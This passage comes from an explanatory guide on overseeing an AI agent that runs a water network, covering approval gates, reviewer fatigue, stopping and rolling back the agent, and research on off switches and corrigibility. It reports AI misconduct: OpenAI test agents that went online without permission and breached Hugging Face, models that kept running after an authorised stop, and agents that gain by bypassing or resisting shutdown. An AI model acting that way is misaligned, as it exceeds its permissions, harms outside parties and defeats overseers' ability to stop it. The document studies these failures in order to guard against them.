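The threshold of four bursts is the weakest. If the town normally has 24 bursts a year, spread evenly, four districts should have about 1.2 in eight weeks, and they would reach four by chance about 4 percent of the time. If the agent doubled the burst rate, they would reach four only about 23 percent of the time, so the trial would probably miss the damage. A threshold of three would detect the damage more often but raise a false alarm in about one trial in eight. The utility can also inspect a few old pipes before and after the trial, which may reveal wear before any pipe bursts.

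Even in the last stage, the utility could run the old schedule on one randomly chosen day a week. It would lose about a seventh of the savings, but it could keep comparing the two schedules and check every week that the old one still works.

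## Placing human approval where it matters

Throughout the staged trial, people keep control of the ten actions a day that the utility can't easily undo. The agent may propose one, but the action waits at an approval gate until a person or a fixed rule permits it. If the utility gated every action instead, approving all 200 at two minutes each would take 6 hours 40 minutes a day, compared with 20 minutes for the ten.

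More checking doesn't always make the network safer, which weakens the case for paying a full-time reviewer. Someone who approves hundreds of harmless requests tends to get worse at spotting a harmful one, so extra approval steps can make the important ones less effective.

### Four arrangements

| What a person does | What this catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | An action that looks wrong on its own | Harm that builds up over several actions, and whatever a tired reviewer overlooks |
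| Sets a rule for each class of action | Every action in a class that the rule blocks or sends for approval | A harmful action in a class that runs freely, or one with the wrong label |
| Approves a whole plan | A bad aim or method, before anything happens | Departures from the plan, and surprises along the way |
| Watches and can interrupt | Trouble that develops slowly | Anything that finishes before the person reacts |

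The utility can combine these. It could approve a campaign once and set a rule that lets the R1 changes within it run freely while an engineer watches the pressures. Only the ten R3 and R4 actions would then need individual approval.

Monitoring is a poor safeguard for irreversible actions. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control, which aims to prevent failures, from oversight, which mainly detects and corrects them. An engineer who sees a reservoir draining may have hours to stop it, but once a notice has gone out, the engineer can only deal with the consequences.

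### Fatigue and misplaced trust

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a related problem, automation bias, as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. The strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

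Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Someone reviewing all the water agent's actions would reach 50 in about six hours. But fatigue explains only part of the failure, since even testers early in a session approved about five in six of the dangerous commands.

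The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, which may matter a lot. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, and the evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did tasks from their real jobs. An engineer who would have to answer for a flooded street would probably read more carefully. In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

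People who check an agent's results carefully don't always check its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Similarly, an engineer who studies the leakage figures every morning may barely glance at an agent's request to close a valve.

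Operators also cannot rely on reviewers to know when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes made errors the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants missed 43 of 71 such errors, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on the others.

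A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a visible one, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an occasional drill wouldn't keep the utility's reviewers alert for long.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a tiring reviewer with a simple formula:

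reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *n* is the number of requests so far and *C* is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. If *C* is 25 and a person reviews all 200 of the water agent's actions without a rest, their reliability falls to the minimum of 20 percent by the 65th action and averages about 38 percent over all 200. A person who reviews only ten actions stays at 100 percent.

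In Turan's simulation of 125 coding actions, also with a *C* of 25, when the reviewer saw every action, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer saw 64 percent of all actions, 42 percent of the dangerous ones got through. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody has fitted the curve to real people. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, which is far too generous, judging by Anthropic's testers.

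*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests having reviewers work in shifts and rotate between tasks, and keeping their job separate from that of anyone who benefits from an approval. At the utility, a manager whose bonus depends on pumping costs shouldn't approve discharges.

### Approving classes and plans

People may not use rules for whole classes of actions in the way that would save them attention. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software jobs to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action, a second decided only the cases that an AI reviewer referred to them, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and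 reading private information.

The group with rules blocked about 40 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 percent for the group that approved everything and 54 percent for the group with the AI reviewer. People in the rules group chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which returned most decisions to them. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. It isn't clear why they approved more than the other groups did, but they may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with the risky cases. They also didn't reliably save time, counting the time spent setting rules.

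A rule for a whole class of actions reduces the approval workload only if it decides some cases in advance. The utility's rule does this by letting 190 actions run without approval. No human reviews these actions, even if one would make a harmful change, so they still depend on software limits.

People seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans its coding agent presents, but only 3 percent of individual requests. They may reject many plans as a matter of taste, so this doesn't show that reviewing plans catches more dangerous actions. A plan also can't account for what the agent learns after approval. If the agent planned to drain a reservoir on a day when it expected rain, and the rain never came, the approval should lapse.

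### How people supervise agents in practice

The broadest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that customers' agents took through Anthropic's models. They had Anthropic's model Claude judge how risky each call was, whether it was reversible and whether a human was involved. They separately studied whole sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

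About 8,000 of the calls, or 0.8 percent, appeared irreversible. A human appeared to be involved in 73 percent of all calls. These are separate averages, so we can't tell from them whether anyone checked the irreversible calls. Human involvement fell from 87 percent on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on complex ones, where a reviewer might be most useful.

The figures for human involvement are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement when there was none. The researchers also couldn't tell real actions from tests, or see how separate calls combined. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and all came from one company's customers, so a water utility's agent might not show the same pattern.

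New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent to about 9 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Many interruptions were unrelated to danger. For example, 17 percent of them happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

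Data from outside the company suggest that people mostly correct agents after they have acted, which would be too late if an agent had discharged something into a river. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted the agent in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns but objected to the finished work after about 46 percent of prompts.

More recent figures show people delegating even more to AI. By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic then began making an automated reviewer the default on most of its plans.

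### Automated reviewers

Anthropic's reviewer is a separate model that checks proposed actions and blocks those it classifies as too dangerous. In the test with 1,053 people, it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. The human testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so adding their review would have stopped few more.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewer did worse on real work, missing 17 percent of 52 cases where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of these misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up work as permission to overwrite the project's history. An operator can reduce such mistakes by stating exactly what each approval covers. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system passes the decision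 to a person.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at OpenAI, in which a second agent decides whether a coding agent may act outside its restricted workspace. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often, and that the reviewer approves around 99 percent of the actions it sees. That is even higher than the human approval rate at Anthropic, so we can't tell from a high approval rate alone whether a reviewer is careful.

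The utility can estimate how much a reviewer would lower the risk. Without a reviewer, the yearly chance of a serious error among the irreversible actions was about 52 percent. A reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of errors lowers it to 47 percent, and one who catches 89 percent lowers it to about 8 percent. To reach the 5 percent target, a reviewer would have to catch 93 percent. The 13.6 and 89 percent catch rates come from coding, so the utility would have to measure its own reviewers' rate, for instance by inserting fake requests that can't take effect. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

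### Agents that pause to ask

An agent can also pause on its own to ask for human input. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than human interruptions did. In 35 percent of these pauses it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asked for approval or confirmation before acting.

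Letting the agent ask questions helps when it recognises its own uncertainty. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its work and the other only 29.6 percent, perhaps because the second was better at identifying its doubtful cases. But an agent that is confidently wrong about the river has no reason to ask. The utility should therefore use questions to supplement the gate, not replace it, even if the agent hasn't asked anything for a month.

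### What an approver needs to see

Permission requests often show a command but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found uninformative requests in 31 of them and users who had approved everything automatically in 80. An approver needs to know what an action will do, how to recover from it, what the alternatives are and how much time is left to decide. For the water agent, a request might contain the following.

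| What the approver needs | Request to drain the east reservoir for cleaning |
|---|---|
| Effect | With yesterday's transfer to the west side, the east side would have 6 hours of stored water instead of 30 |
| Recovery route | Two engineers can refill it in three days, if the river is high enough |
| Alternatives | Clean half at a time, or wait until the west reservoir is full |
| Time left | Cleaning can wait 12 days, and without an answer the reservoir stays full |

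The mention of yesterday's transfer matters because a request, like the email that carried part of a private certificate, can look harmless to someone who doesn't know the earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers decide better when they can see those steps.

Each of 80 volunteers used one of four displays, and together they made 960 decisions. Half the requests were harmful.

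| What reviewers saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The description and exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

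Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it by effect may have helped further, but the estimate ranges from a 20-point reduction in harmful approvals to a 4-point increase. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the last two displays. Real reviewers see far fewer harmful requests than these volunteers did, and may be less watchful.

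Hossain and colleagues cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which a display that helped people find errors faster also gave them false confidence. They therefore link each stated effect to the records behind it so that a reviewer can check it.

Their test covered only the first row of the utility's request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission requests should also show how recoverable an action is. The case for the other two rows is mostly common sense. An approver who isn't shown an alternative may think they must either drain the reservoir or leave it dirty, and one who doesn't know the deadline may rush a decision that could wait a week.

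### Requiring evidence at the point of action

Some questions don't need human judgement at all. In June 2026, Salfeld-Nebgen, in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposed that high-risk actions should depend on evidence from outside the agent, much as a pharmacist needs a valid prescription. The agent can plan freely but has no power to carry out these actions itself. The process has four steps:

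1. The agent says what it wants to do. The gate gives the request a unique number and lists the evidence required.
2. The agent collects a statement from each independent source. The source signs it digitally, together with the request number and an expiry time.
3. The gate checks the signatures, numbers and expiry times, then applies a fixed rule. It refuses the request if anything is missing.
4. If the rule is satisfied, the gate carries out the action or issues a narrow permission. It records every decision in a log that reveals tampering.

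To release new software, for example, an agent would need proof that the tests had passed and covered at least 80 percent of the code, that two reviewers had approved it, and that a scan had found no serious security flaws. To prescribe a controlled drug, it would need a valid licence and a check for interactions with the patient's other medicines. The software rule still depends on reviewers, so it moves some judgement to an earlier stage.

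For a river discharge, the utility could require a current permit, a laboratory result showing that the water is clean enough, and a river authority reading showing that the flow is high enough to dilute it. The gate would check the hundredth request as strictly as the first, and the agent couldn't get an exception by arguing for one.

However, a valid signature proves who made a statement, not that it is true. If weeds have blocked the river gauge, the authority will sign a wrong reading. Conditions can also change between the check and the discharge. A short expiry time reduces that risk but can't eliminate it.

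The gate also can't check whether an action is a good idea. As Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges, an agent could request a permitted action for the wrong reason, or reach a harmful result through several permitted steps. The rule may also be incomplete. If nobody thought to require a check for swimmers, the gate will allow a discharge even on the day of the town's river race.

The proposal comes with working software and examples but no trial that measures how many mistakes it prevents. Collecting several signed statements is also too slow and expensive for the 190 routine changes. For the two irreversible actions a day, the utility could require the signed statements before asking an engineer for approval. The engineer wouldn't have to check the permit or the flow, and could spend the two minutes deciding whether the town should discharge anything that day.

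## Stopping the system in time

Approval gates hold back the water agent's ten riskiest actions each day, but the agent makes its other 190 changes without approval. If some of those go wrong, the utility has to stop the agent without leaving the network in worse condition.

### Four kinds of stop

| Kind of stop | What it does | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | The agent starts nothing new but keeps its plan and memory | Open valves and queued instructions |
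| Withdrawing permissions | Pumps and valves reject the agent's commands, though the agent may still be running | Commands that the equipment accepted earlier |
| Ending the process | The agent's software stops running | Open valves, queued instructions and any other copies of the agent |
| Moving to a safe state | Equipment goes to settings that people can leave without causing further harm | Effects that have already happened |

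Ending the process can itself do harm, because the equipment stays in the state the agent left it in. In a robotic laboratory, a halt that stops a slow drip of catalyst is probably harmless, but one that also cuts off the cooling could let a half-finished reaction overheat. If the water agent stops while draining a reservoir, the outlet stays open. A halt can also interrupt a change that is safe only when complete. For example, if the agent has sped up a pump but not yet opened the valve that relieves the pressure, the pump keeps running at the higher speed with the valve closed.

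Stopping an agent also doesn't cancel the instructions it has already sent. If an engineer ends the agent's process at five o'clock, a notice scheduled for six will still go out. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) cites Carey and Everitt's requirement that shutdown should not itself cause harm, which covers such cases.

The safe state is often different from "off". If a water utility switched off all its pumps, tanks would empty, and low pressure can let dirty water into cracked pipes. Returning to the old pumping schedule is safer, as long as it works without the agent and can run until people take over. An engineer has less time to take over when a district has 6 hours of stored water than when it has 30.

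The utility would usually withdraw the agent's permissions first, then cancel its queued instructions and return the equipment to the old schedule. It can shut down the agent last, after saving its logs and plans, which engineers will need to work out what happened.

### The time budget

An agent keeps acting until the stop takes effect. If it takes *r* actions a minute, then

actions before the stop = *r* × (detection time + decision time + halting time)

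The water agent takes one action every 7.2 minutes. Suppose an engineer needs 30 minutes to notice a problem, 10 to decide what to do and 2 to withdraw the agent's permissions. In those 42 minutes, the agent takes about six more actions (42 ÷ 7.2). An agent that acted once a second would take 2,520.

A faster off switch would hardly help, because halting takes only 2 of the 42 minutes. If an alarm cut detection time from 30 minutes to 5, the agent would take about two further actions instead of six. The formula also gives a speed limit for the agent. If the utility can tolerate only three further actions and can't respond in less than 42 minutes, the agent should act no more than once every 14 minutes.

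A single action can keep doing harm, so the number of actions doesn't measure the damage. An outlet releasing 50 litres a second will release 126,000 litres in 42 minutes. At Knight Capital, each minute of delay cost about $10 million on average.

For actions that can't be undone, the utility can add a waiting period longer than its response time. If it holds every approved customer notice for an hour before sending it, an engineer who needs 42 minutes to respond can still cancel a bad one. A delay doesn't suit urgent actions, such as a warning not to drink the water.

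The utility can also give the agent permissions that expire every 15 minutes unless monitoring software renews them. If the monitor fails or detects a problem, the agent automatically loses control and the old schedule takes over.

### The off-switch game

A stop may fail if the AI system can prevent it. The system can have a reason to do so even without a survival instinct, because it usually can't achieve its goal once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an AI would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

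In their model, an AI wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth *u* to the human, and it has three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth E[*u*], the average of *u* over everything the AI thinks possible.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. A human who knows *u* will allow the action if *u* is positive and switch the AI off if *u* is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(*u*, 0)].

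Whatever *u* turns out to be, max(*u*, 0) is at least as large as *u* and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages:

E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0)

So the AI never loses by deferring to such a human. If it thinks the action could be either good or bad, it expects to gain.

The network-wide pressure change from the cost-benefit example had a 0.6 chance of gaining 10 and a 0.4 chance of losing 12. Acting at once has an expected value of 1.2. Deferring to an engineer who knows whether the pipes will hold has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The gain of 4.8 equals the pilot's option value because the engineer's answer provides the same information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise compare their result to the rule that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

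### Human error and hidden information

Engineers make mistakes, which weakens the result. Suppose the engineer gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the pipes are sound or weak. Deferring is then worth

6 × (1 − *e*) − 4.8 × *e* = 6 − 10.8*e*

This falls below 1.2, the value of acting at once, when *e* exceeds about 44 percent. The agent therefore has a reason to defer even to a fairly unreliable engineer. But if the agent is 99 percent sure that the pipes will hold, an error rate of just 1.2 percent makes acting at once the better choice. The utility most needs to stop an agent that is confident and wrong, but such an agent has the least reason to defer.

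*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives a similar example of an assistant that is 90 percent sure its user will like a hotel. Booking at once has an expected value of 40 and asking first has an expected value of 40.5, so a small chance of mishearing the answer could make asking the worse choice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the AI's beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

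σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, and P(correction) is the chance that the person overrules the AI's best guess. Deferring becomes more attractive as the AI's uncertainty grows, and less attractive if the person's answers have little to do with what is best. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

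A designer can't solve this by making the AI uncertain about everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty makes the system less useful, because it can no longer identify which actions are worth proposing.

The result also depends on stopping the AI before it acts. If the engineer can intervene only afterwards, but can then undo all the damage at a loss of *k*, the action is worth E[max(*u*, −*k*)]. With a *k* of 2, the pressure change is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2. If the damage is irreversible, the change is worth 1.2, the same as with no off switch. The engineer can still use the off switch to prevent further irreversible actions.

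The human may also lack information that the AI has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant helping someone delete files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two the deletion code works on. Each combination is equally likely.

| Operating system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
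|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user does best by refusing on the old system and agreeing on the new one, which is worth (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75, so the assistant does better by sometimes bypassing the user, even though the user is perfectly rational.

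If the assistant could tell the user everything it knew, it could safely leave the decision to the user. This is another reason to show the water engineer the evidence behind each request. However, Garber and colleagues find cases where limited communication, or a better-informed human, makes the AI defer less.

The game makes other assumptions that may not hold. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that the AI must already be trying to serve the human's interests, and getting an AI to do that is an unsolved problem. Neth adds that an AI designed to guard against the worst case may sometimes prefer not to receive new information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the AI could learn about *u* elsewhere, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI agents in practice usually treat their goal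 as settled, and so have no uncertainty to make them defer. The game shows what gives an AI a reason to defer, but an operator can't assume that its own agent meets the conditions.

### Interruptions that don't distort learning

An agent that learns from experience may learn to avoid being interrupted. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes and 1 for the more important job of carrying a box in from outside. But it rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore earns an average of only 0.5, and the robot may learn to stay inside, although the person only meant to keep it dry.

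Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, interruptions don't change what it learns to do. In their model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's own choice of action. The agent should then keep learning as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Some learning methods already have this property. Two common ones, Q-learning and Sarsa, score an action by its immediate reward plus the value of what comes next, reduced by a factor γ because it comes later:

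- Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action)
- Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Suppose the best next action is worth 10, but a person interrupts and forces one worth 2. Q-learning still uses 10 to update its estimate of the previous action, so the interruption doesn't lower that estimate. Sarsa uses 2 and gradually learns to avoid situations where people interrupt. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that policy-gradient methods also lack this property but can sometimes be modified to have it. These methods are now common in training language models.

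The proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is not true if it can permanently damage the system. The proof also requires some presses of the stop button to have no effect early in training, so that the agent can explore enough. The share of such presses shrinks towards zero, but no utility should accept them on live pipes. The result matters mainly to developers who train agents in simulation and to operators whose agents keep learning while in use.

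### The corrigibility problem

Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists four conditions that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. A corrigible system

- tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
- doesn't manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as an off switch, if they break;
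- preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops.

These conditions are hard to build into a single score for the AI to maximise. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy a five-part version of them in every environment of a broad class. It proposes separate rewards in a fixed order of priority, with safety ahead of the task. This order stops any saving on pumping costs, however large, from outweighing the penalty for disabling the off switch, which could happen if the two were added into one score.

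Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, prevent anyone from pressing it, or leave it alone. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what would happen if it kept running will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the button, and one that prefers what would happen after shutdown will press it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button.

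Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting but drop it when told to. An urgent request to an AI is likewise evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and an AI that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. Thorstad concludes that fears of an AI causing a catastrophe because nobody can shut it down depend on substantial extra assumptions, such as that the AI would largely ignore human preferences.

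This is a good reply to the claim that the theorem alone makes catastrophe likely, but it is less reassuring to an operator, because smaller failures need weaker assumptions. An agent could care about people's wishes and still think the engineer has misread a gauge. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that current models carried on after an authorised request to stop in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of trials, depending on the setting. The utility should therefore withdraw permissions at the pumps and valves, where the stop doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

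Proposed remedies can make an agent less useful. Cullen and colleagues train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. Thorstad describes a simple game in which such an agent can collect more coins by extending its run from two steps to five. It extends the run only half the time, however many extra coins it could collect. A water agent trained this way might be as likely to stop tonight as to spend another week finding a leak. A utility whose old schedule still works can probably tolerate that loss, but an operator with no substitute for its agent may not be able to.

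*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) explores the untested idea of giving an AI the main goal of being shut down, with its useful work as a secondary goal. The AI would run behind a weak inner barrier and a much stronger outer one, with an off switch between them. An AI capable enough to be dangerous should be able to cross the inner barrier, and would then switch itself off. Conitzer acknowledges that the AI might instead shut itself down in a harmful way, or first take other actions to make sure the shutdown succeeds.

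### OpenAI's test agents, May to July 2026

In mid-2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests communicated without permission, reached the internet and entered the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's technical report, reports the alert of 27 June.

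| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves its first unauthorised message for other agents | None |
| Late May | An internal team sees unauthorised messages and internet access | The leaders of the July response don't learn how significant this is |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | On-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 5 July | Agent activity causes an outage | Staff open an incident, clean up and later restart the tests |
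| By 8 July | Agents are communicating and online again | None for 11 days |
| 9 to 13 July | Agents enter outside companies' systems | Hugging Face discloses a breach on 16 July |
| 19 July | Another security alert | OpenAI investigates and begins stopping the tests |

OpenAI began stopping the tests 68 days after the first message, although a team had seen signs about seven weeks before the stop and an alert had reached on-call staff 22 days before it. In the time budget, detection ends only when the warning reaches someone who understands it and has the authority to stop the system.

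The clean-up in early July removed the agents' messages and blocked one way of gaining access, but the agents found others within days. OpenAI had restarted the tests before it understood the extent of the problem. The water utility has a rule meant to prevent restarting too early. Under that rule, a trial resumes only after engineers have found the cause and tested a fix.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI discovered the second breakout. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, based partly on an OpenAI engineer's August talk, reports that staff learned of it from Hugging Face's disclosure. According to OpenAI's later timeline, its own alert on 19 July started the investigation, which linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

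OpenAI now sends automatic alerts to researchers and security engineers, and is setting clearer rules on who can stop a test or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is probably the most useful change for other operators, because responders must now stop the activity if they are still unsure. At its current pace, the water agent could take about four more actions in 30 minutes, but a fast software agent could take far more. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

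OpenAI had software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but didn't run it on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had the benefit of hindsight, and the June alert shows that a warning may not lead anyone to stop the system.

Stopping the tests didn't reveal everything the company's agents had done. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that outside researchers had found further unauthorised activity, some of it from May to July. The researchers attributed it to a separate group of agents that apparently also came from OpenAI.

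### People who can take over

An operator may hesitate to stop an agent if nobody else can do its work. The water utility can run the network on its old schedule on an ordinary day, but the schedule doesn't cover a burst main during a heatwave. If that happens while the agent is off, an engineer has to control the pumps and valves by hand.

An engineer who mostly watches an agent gets little practice at choosing settings and gradually loses a feel for normal pressure in each district. New staff may never have run the network without the agent, and may rely on its summaries and alarms, which disappear when it stops. The engineer is then likely to take over in the hardest conditions with little recent practice.

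Conitzer describes an extreme case in which people come to depend on a powerful AI that keeps trying and failing to shut itself down, until one day it succeeds. On a smaller scale, a utility could lose a system it depends on because of a software fault or a supplier's bankruptcy.

Running the old schedule one day a week tests the schedule but gives people no practice at manual control. For that, the utility needs timed drills:

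1. Set a target, such as stable pressure under manual control within 30 minutes of the stop, with no tap below 20 metres.
2. Rehearse in a simulator, then in one district at a quiet time, with a supervisor ready to end the drill.
3. Introduce a harmless fault without warning the shift on duty, and turn off the agent's summaries along with the agent.
4. Record separately how long people take to notice, decide, halt the agent and stabilise the network.
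5. Send a harmless command from the agent's account to confirm that the pumps reject it, and check that the queue is empty.
6. Repeat with every shift, including nights and new staff, and sometimes keep the agent off for a day or more.

The utility should plan around the slow drills as well as the average. Suppose the time from fault to halt in five drills is 25, 28, 31, 42 and 84 minutes. The average is 42 minutes, enough time for the agent to take about six more actions. But if the 84-minute drill was the only one at night, the agent might take about twelve during a real fault at night. The one-hour wait for customer notices would also be too short.

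A few successful drills are weak evidence that staff can stop the agent in time. If results are independent, ten passes in a row give 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 26 percent. Staff who expect a drill may also do better than they would in a real emergency. A failed drill is more informative because the utility can see which step took too long. Until the staff pass, the utility can slow the agent down or let it control fewer districts.

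## Undoing and repairing what the system did

After the utility stops the water agent and returns the pumps to their old schedule, some of the agent's changes may remain, such as altered database records, contractor bookings and new settings on valves that the schedule doesn't control. Someone has to find these changes and reverse them or repair their effects. Database engineers have worked on this problem for decades, and most recovery methods for AI agents adapt database techniques.

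### Copies, logs and transactions

The simplest method is to restore a saved copy. If the utility copies all its settings at midnight and the agent goes wrong at five in the afternoon, engineers can put the midnight settings back. But this also discards every useful change since midnight, including any that the engineers made by hand.

A log that records the old value, the new value and the time of each change lets engineers reverse one change and leave the rest. If they reverse several changes to the same setting, they have to start with the newest. Suppose the agent lowered a pressure target from 30 metres to 28 and then to 25. Reversing the later change returns the target to 28, and then reversing the earlier one returns it to 30. In the opposite order, the target would end up at 28. The software should also write each log entry before it makes the change, because otherwise a crash could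 leave a change unrecorded.

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all or none take effect. Until the program commits the transaction, the database can discard the whole group. After the commit, other programs can read and use the new values, and only a further change can restore the old ones.

An operator can easily miss the moment after which a rollback no longer works. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi tested a database tool and found that it committed each update before reporting back, so the database's rollback command could no longer undo it. They could still restore the old values, but only because they had saved them separately.

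### A saga that fails at step three

A transaction works because one database controls everything inside it. No comparable system can hold back the effects of a valve, a contractor and a bank until all three are ready. Even within a database, a long transaction can tie up records that other programs need. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a job into short transactions that commit one at a time. If they don't all succeed, the system runs compensating transactions to repair the partial work.

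Suppose the water agent wants to test an old main for leaks, using valves that it can work remotely.

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open a link valve so that the next district supplies the homes | Close the link valve |
| 2 | Shut off the old main at both ends | Reopen the old main |
| 3 | Start a pump that raises the pressure in the main | Stop the pump and release the pressure |
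| 4 | Book a crew to repair any leak | Cancel the crew for a fixed fee |

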